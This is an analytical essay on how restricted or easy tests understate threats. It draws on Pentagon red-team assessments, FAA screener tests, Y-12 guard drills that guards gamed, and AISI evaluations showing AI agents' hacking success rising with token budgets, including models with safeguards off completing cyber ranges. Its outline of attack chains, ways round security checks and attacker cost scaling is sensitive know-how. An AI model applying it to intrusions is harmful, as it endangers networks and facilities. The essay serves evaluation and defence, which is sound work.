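P(damage) = P(attacker gets in) × P(damage, once the attacker is in)

A test that starts with the red team inside the network measures only how likely an intruder is to succeed after getting in. Suppose that chance is 80%, but only one attacker in ten could get in. An outside attacker's overall chance of success would then be 8%, and quoting the 80% figure instead would overstate the danger tenfold.

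Test organisations and NSA officials rejected the objection. They said that real adversaries do not face the time and budget limits that testers do, and that the Pentagon grants the extra access and information to imitate moderate to advanced attackers more closely. The help replaces months of spying that the test schedule leaves no time for. This is reasonable if a real attacker could obtain the same access and information, and there is good evidence that many could. The personnel office's intruders began with a contractor's credentials. At most of the commands that DOT&E assessed in fiscal 2023, the outer defences were effective, but defences against attackers who had got past them were often weak. DOT&E considered a persistent adversary "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time".

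Physical access is also easier to get than programme officials may assume. DOT&E sponsors teams that try to enter secure buildings and then reach the computers inside. In their nine missions in fiscal 2025, the teams found weaknesses at several military sites that made attacks on the sites' networks possible.

Many of the failures in GAO's report also did not depend on special help for the testers. Anyone can look up a default password, and several teams defeated a weapon's defences with free software or information from the internet. Access to design documents does not explain why operators failed to notice a team that made no effort to hide.

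Even so, the officials' complaint points to a real gap in the public record. GAO does not list what access each team had when it took control of a weapon, so readers can't tell which results apply to a remote attacker and which only to someone already inside. The difference can matter a great deal, as it did for the weapon that kept out remote users but not insiders. Reporting results separately for each starting point would answer most of the objection. But the officials often had weak evidence for their own claims. Many told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security assessment. Officials from one agency could only list the security controls they had installed.

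### How much would an unrestricted attacker find?

The public reports document the limits on time, tools and routes, and give some evidence that tests with these limits undercount flaws. DOT&E told GAO that longer tests generally find more flaws than shorter ones, but neither office has published a figure for how many more. GAO concluded that the known flaws are a small fraction of the total, but it inferred this from the restrictions and did not measure it.

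There is a way to make a rough estimate when two teams examine the same system. If the first finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the total is approximately

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. Suppose that the first team finds 20 flaws, the developers fix none, and the second team finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

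The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Pentagon testers use the easiest way in, so two teams will tend to find the same obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones. This increases *m* and makes the estimate too low. A second team that has read the first team's report will also find more of the same flaws. GAO mentions one team that exploited 10 flaws from earlier assessments, but does not give the other numbers needed for the estimate. The Pentagon may have them in its classified reports.

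Even a good estimate of the number of flaws would not be enough to determine how much more damage an unrestricted attacker could do. If a red team has already taken over a weapon completely, another flaw gives the attacker another route to the same result, but a single undiscovered flaw can matter a great deal in a weapon that has passed every test.

### Better defences or weaker attackers

Later DOT&E reports contain signs of progress. Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, reports that red teams found it harder to break into the Pentagon's networks in fiscal 2018, although DOT&E estimated that defences were not improving faster than adversaries' abilities. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E again noted that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access.

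A red team may fail because the defences have improved or because the team isn't good enough, and there is evidence for both explanations. Several commands detected and stopped more attacks in 2023 than in earlier years, and DOT&E found that commands almost always do better after receiving its recommendations. But DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, which covers fiscal 2019, describes a "widening gap" between the red teams' abilities and those of hostile states. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E blamed shortages of staff and resources for its limited ability to portray such attackers. A year later it reported that the teams had lost many of their experienced members, partly because private companies paid better, and that replacing them would take many years.

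The shortages continued into fiscal 2025. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained attackers, expertise in clouds, radio links and AI, and more realistic networks to attack. If the best real attackers improve and the red teams do not, a fall in the red teams' success rate in tests may give a false impression of safety.

The defenders also had help, which makes the results harder to interpret. Navy ships reported more incidents during the 2025 assessments than before, and DOT&E credited an onboard cyber defence team and the response plans it circulated before each assessment. The improvement will carry over to real attacks if the ships keep the team and the plans. Otherwise, the crews in the assessments were better prepared than those a real attacker would meet.

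The figures for weapons are also hard to interpret. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. It blamed the failures mainly on vulnerability to cyberattack, though its survivability ratings also cover other threats. Even if the true rate had stayed at 30%, a sample of 12 would contain at least six survivable systems about 12% of the time. The weapons tested also differ from year to year.

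DOT&E, the office that collects these figures, has become much smaller. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed a reorganisation that the Secretary of Defense ordered in May 2025. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. DOT&E says part of the drop in programmes came from merging entries on its list, which would mean that fewer than 92 lost oversight. But GAO found that the staff cuts limit how widely and thoroughly the office can oversee testing.

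The largest gap may be among weapons that the Pentagon is trying to field quickly. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these fast-track efforts, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests.

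## Security drills at airports and a nuclear weapons plant

Before September 2001, US airport screeners found the government's standard test objects more easily than simulated bombs like those a terrorist might carry. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards won a mock battle in 2003 after two of them had watched simulations of the attacks the day before. These tests made the defenders' job easier, which makes a defence look stronger than it is, just as restricting the attackers did in the Pentagon's hacking tests.

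### What the airport tests measured

From 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to screen all passengers and their carry-on bags, and most airlines hired security companies to do it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) describes how FAA agents tested the screeners by posing as passengers and trying to carry dangerous objects through checkpoints in their bags or on their bodies. The agents gave no warning, so screeners could not prepare for a particular day.

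But they could prepare for particular objects. The agents often used a standard set that included guns, and the FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 if a screener missed one. Agents also carried simulated bombs made of fake explosives and off-the-shelf parts, which were harder to spot. The FAA regarded these as a training tool and issued no fines for missing them. Airlines therefore had a financial reason to focus on the standard objects, although GAO does not report whether they did.

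In 1978, airport screeners missed 13% of test objects, which the FAA and the airlines considered "significant and alarming". By 1987, they missed 20%. The FAA has kept its results secret since 1997, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2001) gave Congress a general description nine days after the September 11 attacks. Detection had continued to decline between 1991 and 1999, and it fell significantly as tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might try.

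Without the secret figures, outsiders cannot tell how far the 80% detection rate of 1987 overstated the chance of catching a well-hidden bomb. It fairly clearly did overstate it, though, because someone planning an attack would choose an object that is hard to find.

The standard tests still measured skill. In 1998, the FAA and another country tested screeners in both countries with the same objects and procedures, and the other country's screeners found more than twice as many. GAO attributed the poor American results largely to inexperience and inadequate training. Staff turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports, and some screeners earned less than workers at their airports' fast-food restaurants. The easy test objects made the consequences of these problems look less serious.

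Checkpoint tests also did not cover people who avoided the checkpoint. GAO agents used fake police badges to bypass screening at two airports. In 1998 and 1999, staff of the Transportation Department's inspector general tried to enter secure areas at eight major airports, succeeded in 68% of their tests and boarded aircraft 117 times. In a later round, they still got in more than 30% of the time. Dillingham told Congress that nobody yet fully knew which weaknesses had contributed to the September 11 attacks, so the attacks alone did not prove that the checkpoint tests had been too easy.

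### A score that rose while detection fell

The FAA combined its results for standard objects and simulated bombs in carry-on bags into one detection rate and reported that it had almost met its improvement goal for fiscal 1999. But GAO found that screeners had become worse at detecting both kinds of object. The combined rate had risen only because agents, who chose which objects to carry, had used more of the easy ones.

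If *w* is the share of tests that use standard objects, and *d*ₛ and *d*_b are the detection rates for standard objects and simulated bombs, the combined rate is

*D* = *w* × *d*ₛ + (1 − *w*) × *d*_b

The real rates are secret, but invented ones show how this can happen:

| | Standard objects found | Simulated bombs found | Share of tests with standard objects | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
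| First year | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Second year | 78% | 38% | 80% | 70% |

The combined detection rate rises by ten points even though each separate rate falls by two. If the mix of tests had stayed the same, the combined rate would have fallen to 58%.

FAA officials said they had not known that the mix would change and had not considered its effect. GAO recommended separate goals for the two kinds of object. The FAA agreed with the intent but refused because the Transportation Department wanted to limit how many goals it had.

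### The guards who saw the attacks in advance

Y-12 makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make a bomb. The plant belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), and the contractor Wackenhut supplied its guards in 2003. A live mock attack cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the plant simulated most attacks on a computer and checked selected results with live exercises.

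On 26 June 2003, the guards defended the plant in four scenarios and won them all, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The result made the plant's federal manager suspicious, and he asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but someone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain early events which attack was under way. Guards told the investigators that word of the remaining targets also spread through the lower ranks after the first scenario.

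Both guards denied that what they had seen affected their actions or their directions to others. Investigators couldn't measure how much the leak helped, and the simulations may have been too pessimistic. The exercise was supposed to test this realistically. After the leak, nobody could tell whether the guards had won through skill, better information or an error in the predictions, and the investigators concluded that the results were unreliable.

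They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar behaviour going back to the mid-1980s:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the mock attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, they reportedly did so about three weeks ahead.
- A guard followed the mock attackers on their tour of the plant to see which targets interested them.
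- Guards parked trucks where they could use them as barricades.
- Managers replaced weaker guards with better ones, or kept six or seven extra guards armed and ready.
- Guards disabled the laser gear that registers simulated gunshots, for example by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing mud or Vaseline on the sensors.

No documents supported these accounts. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied passing on secret information. They said that training and tests both focused on the plant's weakest points, so a guard might mistake ordinary preparation for a tip-off. That could explain some of the accounts, but not the tampering or the extra guards. One of the two knew of past tampering and said that managers had acted when they caught someone. Another company official had admitted to the department that exercises had included standby guards. The DOE Office of Inspector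 General found the testimony credible, but the testimony does not establish how many tests were affected.

The contractor also had a conflict of interest. Its staff helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on how well it performed.

*Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes an exercise run by an inspection team from the department's headquarters. Unnamed witnesses called the results "pretty ugly". This is thin evidence, but it suggests that outside testers could get results less favorable to the guards.

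### The intrusion of July 2012

At around 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two middle-aged men broke into Y-12, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The three peace activists cut through the fences around the building that held the highly enriched uranium, defaced its walls and beat on one with a hammer, but did not get inside.

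The alarms worked, but the guards responded badly, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which was against the rules, and missed the intruders even though they were in the picture. A fixed camera covering the same area had been broken for about six months. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

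The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to the patrol car and surrendered. The officer let them take things out of their backpacks and did not draw a weapon. A supervisor then arrived and secured the scene, and the plant went into lockdown.

Frequent false alarms may have contributed. Oak Ridge Today reported from congressional hearings that animals had set off many of them, which might have "numbed" the guards. An exercise can easily miss this problem because guards who have put on laser gear know an attack is coming, so they take the alarm seriously. On an ordinary night, they have to recognise one real alarm among many false ones.

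### How the plant had earned its high ratings

Senior officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for Y-12, had considered the plant one of their better-performing sites. Since at least 2010, official reports had indicated that its physical security worked as intended. But the federal office at the plant based its quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters based its high ratings on those reports.

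In May 2012, two months before the break-in, department inspectors tested the alarm system. They found a high probability that it would detect intruders, and in July it did. They had not tested whether guards would respond properly. If alarms detected 95% of intruders but guards treated only half of those alarms as real, guards would respond to fewer than 48% of intruders. The 95% figure would be accurate but a poor measure of the plant's safety.

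The plant's routine equipment checks were also too easy. Staff checked whether a device was sending a signal, but not whether all its features worked. One feature had failed, and security and maintenance staff did not know how long it had been out of service. If it had been working, it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone around the building.

A month after the break-in, the department sent inspectors to examine the guards' performance and knowledge. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) established that the test and its answers had circulated widely among the guards and their supervisors. Inspectors had sent the test to the plant's operating contractor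 for an accuracy check, partly because federal officials often lacked the detailed knowledge to do it themselves. The contractor forwarded the test to the guard company, where an officer distributed it as a study aid.

Guard company staff said they had not meant to cheat. Investigators doubted this but had no direct evidence against it. In the email, the officer had warned that it would be unwise for a guard to be holding the questions during an audit. The inspectors rewrote the test, so the leak did not affect the final results. A senior official of the operating contractor said he had handled such material the same way at another high-security site, so similar leaks may have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

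### Why testers use fake weapons and give notice

Some of these weaknesses are necessary to keep the tests safe. *Aviation Security* (2000), Dillingham's April 2000 testimony for GAO, mentions two cases in which simulated bombs used to test screeners ended up aboard aircraft. Real bombs could have destroyed the planes.

Guards at Y-12 were allowed to use deadly force, so they might shoot the mock attackers if a drill came as a complete surprise. Laser gear lets both sides fight without live ammunition, but the guards have to put it on first. Some people at the site, whom the department calls "trusted agents", must also know the plan to keep the exercise safe. The inspector general accepted that contractors sometimes have to fill this role in live exercises, but thought the department should rely on its own experts as much as possible for written tests.

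Testers can often keep the necessary safety precautions while removing much of the help they give the people being tested. They can run a safe drill without telling the guards which wall the attackers will choose, letting them park trucks in front of it, or having agents use the same few objects at every airport. After learning about the standby guards, Wackenhut began recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise with guards in those positions, which made it harder to bring in extras.

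The FAA began using a different method at airports, installing X-ray machines that occasionally add the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know when an image will appear, and nobody has to carry a weapon. The images can vary, and the machines record how often screeners spot them. The machines do not test whether screeners would find an object hidden on someone's body. By March 2000 the FAA had installed only 30 of them, at six airports, and it did not expect to have them everywhere until 2003.

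### What one break-in can show

The 2012 break-in is a single event, but it still counts against the plant's high ratings. It had a 5% chance of succeeding if Y-12 would have stopped 95% of such intrusions and a 50% chance if Y-12 would have stopped only half, so its success was ten times as likely under the second assumption. One break-in can't establish the true rate, however, because the public reports don't give the number of other people who had tried and failed. Investigators also chose to study this case because it was a dramatic failure.

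The state of the plant before the break-in is stronger evidence. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment and let the repair backlog grow without working out the combined effect of the faults. They gave cameras a lower repair priority than another nuclear weapons site did, and reassigned maintenance staff to install new security equipment. The guard contractor had cut patrols to save money. Different companies managed the guards and the security equipment. Earlier plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building had been dropped.

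Drill rules did not cause these failures. A perfectly realistic exercise might have exposed the broken camera sooner, but the camera would have been repaired only if officials acted on the result. *Nuclear Security*, the inspector general's testimony to Congress (Friedman, 2013), describes an "eyes on, hands off" approach to supervising contractors. Some federal officials at Y-12 believed they could not order repairs even when they knew about the faults.

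The break-in also differed too much from the 2003 exercise to count as its real-world result. Nine years separated the two, and the exercise tested whether guards could fight off an attack, while the activists surrendered. Armed thieves might have met stronger resistance and would still have had to get into the building, but they would probably have been better equipped than the activists. The break-in gives a lower bound on what intruders could do, since three people with no plan to fight reached the building's outer wall.

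The airport tests are better evidence that easy test conditions can hide a weakness, because the FAA tested the same workforce with easier and harder objects, and screeners did worse on the harder ones. The detection rates, which would show how much worse, are secret.

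## How computing limits change an AI agent's score

AI testers can make the same kind of comparison as the FAA, and publish the results, by giving one agent the same tasks and changing only how much computing it may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking tasks in 2026. It measured each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model completes four times out of five. For the most capable models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lengthened the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

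AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the findings, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods behind many of them. Both deal with test-time compute, which is the computing a model uses while working on a task, not while being trained.

### How the study worked

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. The tasks came from five public tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The team also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on a cyber range called The Last Ones. AISI had allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on the range.

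In the new experiments, every model used the same simple scaffold, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens depending on the test. When the record of an agent's work grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if the agent kept giving the same answer. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer.

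The researchers did not need to repeat the test at every budget. For tasks marked right or wrong, they recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer. If attempt *i* needed *κᵢ* tokens, it counts as a success at any budget *B* of at least *κᵢ* and as a failure at any smaller budget. The success rate at budget *B* is then

*S*(*B*) = (number of attempts with *κᵢ* ≤ *B*) / (number of attempts)

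AISI estimated time horizons in a similar way. It treated runs that had not succeeded by a given number of tokens as failures, then fitted a logistic curve relating each model's success rate to the time a human expert needs. In its usual form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *h*))

where *h* is the expert's time and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the results. Setting the probability to 80% gives a horizon of *h* = e^((*a* − ln 4)/*b*). A smaller budget turns late successes into failures, which lowers the curve and shortens the horizon.

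This method assumes that an agent starts work the same way whether its budget is large or small. An agent that knew it had few tokens might take shortcuts, and the method would then exaggerate how much a small budget hurts it. The scoring is also generous, because it credits a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. The generous rule is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker who has found the flag can stop.

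### What larger budgets revealed

Success on the capture-the-flag tasks rose steadily with the token budget. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million cap, so their scores there are lower bounds on what they could achieve with more tokens.

The effect was sharper in The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have had a completion rate of zero in a test capped at 10 million.

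Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Results on the public tests were mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared their own caps with the budgets other testers typically allow, using the top of the range where typical budgets varied.

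| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

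The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. AISI's summary gives a much larger increase, about 25%, for the two software tests. The increase is larger mostly because AISI measured it from a starting budget of 1 million tokens, while the published tests of software skills with the largest budgets allow several times that. A tester who already uses a large budget may therefore gain little from raising it.

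The 14-hour horizon is also uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in its hacking suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The evidence that the larger budget considerably lengthens the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure.

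### Why caps cut off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from the testing group METR. The tokens required rose roughly in line with the time a human would take, following

tokens ∝ *h*^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and α is 1. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for that task but stops the agent a quarter of the way through a five-hour task, which it then fails even if it has the skill to finish.

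With a token budget 20 times as large, the measured horizon grew about sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the model would have completed tasks at least 20 times as long. Part of the shortfall may come from the test suite, which has no tasks long enough to measure a 40-hour horizon, but agents also fail for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

The average pattern has many exceptions. With a cap of only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. This is a clear case of a token cap understating what a model can do.

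### Why newer models lose more

Until late 2025, testers had good reason to keep token budgets small. Models tended to lose track of what they had done, plan badly and fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly led to more failure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. The two organisations could not fully separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolds, but they saw the difference between older and newer models within the same type of scaffold.

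McFadyen and colleagues broke the improvement into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two attempts, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six tests analysed this way, and were more reliable on five. On the hacking, mathematics and command-line tests, the newly solvable tasks were mostly harder ones, and these are the gains a small budget is most likely to hide.

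Newer models also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six tests, which partly offsets the effect. If models became efficient enough, an old token cap could stop limiting scores on old tasks. So far, the difficulty of the tasks models can solve has risen more consistently than the number of tokens they need per task has fallen.

### What a cap does to the trend

A fixed token budget distorts the measured pace of progress as well as the dates, because it lowers newer models' scores more than older models' scores. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

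A trend that is 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings a month, so the horizon's doubling time falls from *T* months to *T*/1.6. If the doubling time were 4 months with the small budget, it would be 2.5 months with the large one. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 8 with the small budget and about 28 with the large one.

AISI has also published a doubling time of 4.7 months. Dividing that by 1.6 to get a true figure of 2.9 months would be a mistake, because it would mix the effect of the budget with the effect of choosing different models. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate in February 2026 from leading models released since late 2024, all tested with 2.5 million tokens. The 60% comparison covers only models released over the past year, including stronger ones, such as Mythos Preview, that had already exceeded the earlier trend at the small budget.

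Both trends also depend on a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them moved the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that estimate is fairly stable. The steeper trend is probably less stable because it relies more on horizons near or beyond the longest task in the suite.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent can use its tokens on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. A long attempt lets it build on what it has learned and fix its mistakes, while a fresh start helps if it chose a bad approach early on.

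Short attempts can add up quickly. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a network and tries 50 times, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This holds only if the attempts are independent. If the network has no weakness that the agent knows how to exploit, all 50 will fail. An average success rate of 5% can arise in very different ways:

| Chance per attempt | Average chance of success within 50 attempts |
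|---|---|
| 5% on every network | 92% |
| 10% on half the networks, zero on the rest | 50% |
| 100% on one network in twenty, zero on the rest | 5% |

Repetition helps less on average when the chance of success varies more between targets. On a live network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders, although a careful attacker may learn from it and improve the next attempt.

An agent's score also depends on whether testers use many short attempts or a few long ones. AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. With 100 million tokens, a tester can run 50 short attempts or two long ones. If all the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 92% with the short attempts and 51% with the long ones. But if a task needs 10 million tokens, no number of 2-million-token attempts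 will solve it. In AISI's tests, 8% of tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, so a tester who relied on short attempts would have recorded all of those tasks as failures.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that shared the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro they added only about 3 points, and on SWE-Bench Pro they outscored the long attempt only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. The newest models gained less from restarting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

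These figures count ten attempts as a success if any one is right, which is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the right one. A hacker usually can, because they can see whether they have obtained the data, but this is harder in other work. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, combining three runs by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by at most half a point. Using the answer key to pick the best run added 4.5 points.

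### Where more computing did little

HealthBench is the clearest exception to AISI's main finding. Scores for all six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and a cap hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. An agent can't test a medical answer the way it can run a program or try out an attack, and AISI suggests that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work.

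Yet HealthBench scores did improve with repeated attempts. With the pass mark set at the median score, allowing ten short attempts raised the share of passes from 50% to 78%. The models evidently could give better answers than they usually did, but working longer did not help them find those answers. A patient would also have trouble picking out the better answers without a physician's marking scheme.

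Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a higher average score can hide losses on particular tasks. This matters for estimates of risk because an attacker can use the older model wherever it works better.

Many agents stopped before they ran out of tokens. When they got no feedback, at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents with large budgets each used less than half of their spending allowance, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Raising the cap would not have helped them unless something had also kept them working.

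Other agents used the tokens but gained little from them. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other models to do better on tests. On a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining tokens, roughly 11 million, added only 2.1 points. On harder tests, the agents kept refining their first strategy when they needed a different one.

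Even within computer security, the effect of a larger budget depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive test in which agents investigated attacks. The defensive agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. If this pattern holds more widely, tests with small budgets will understate the abilities of attacking agents more than those of defensive agents.

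### What attackers can afford

Almost all real attackers could afford the budgets AISI has used, which matters because testers would learn little about attackers from a budget none of them could afford. When AISI ran hacking tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost a tester about $3,550.

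However, costs climb steeply on hard tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. If the price rose in proportion to the tokens used, a $10 attempt would become a $250 one. That might be too expensive for a criminal who attacks thousands of small businesses, but it would not be for a state that wants to get into one power company.

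Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that are already hopeless. An attacker who wants to break into as many networks as possible does best with the budget that gives the lowest cost per success, but one who cares about a single target may spend far more.

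Testers therefore need results at both small and large computing budgets. The small budgets show what poorly funded attackers could do, and the large ones show what states and rich criminal groups could do. As the price per token falls, attackers can buy more computing with the same money, so poorly funded attackers will be able to do some of what only richer ones can do now.

### When models finish the hardest range

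Larger budgets also make tests too easy for the best models. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap partly because, without it, these models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. The cap makes the test harder and keeps results comparable over time, but the resulting horizon is no longer an estimate of what the models can do at their best.

David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents beat every public hacking test within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

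AISI responded by building harder cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra) with their safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

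A perfect score does not show how much harder a network the models could have broken into. It also does not prove that they are perfectly reliable, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The success rates alone cannot rank the two Astra models.

Testers can still compare models that always finish a cyber range if they record what each success cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. With a limit of $200 per run, the newer model would have solved the range at least half the time and the older one less than half.

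The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for attacks from inside an unmonitored network, but less clear for a break-in from outside, because a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended and no security team was there to respond.

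Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not break into fully hardened ones. Testers can therefore still use hardened targets as a harder test for later models, although they will need to vary how much computing the model can use to learn whether it would still fail with more.

### Reporting the whole curve

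AISI now tests leading models at several computing budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It reports how many tasks the models can solve at each budget, and how reliably, rather than treating capability as a single number. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is a lower bound on its capability.

A flat curve can mean that an agent is stuck or that it has already done most of the task, so readers need the score to tell which. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, both levelled off before reaching 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the skill to go further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

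Publishing curves would be a large change from current practice. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources of test results, 42 did not report the token budget and 57 did not report a step limit. Without these, readers can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from one that ran out of tokens. Comparing two sources is even harder, since one may have allowed ten times as much computing as the other.

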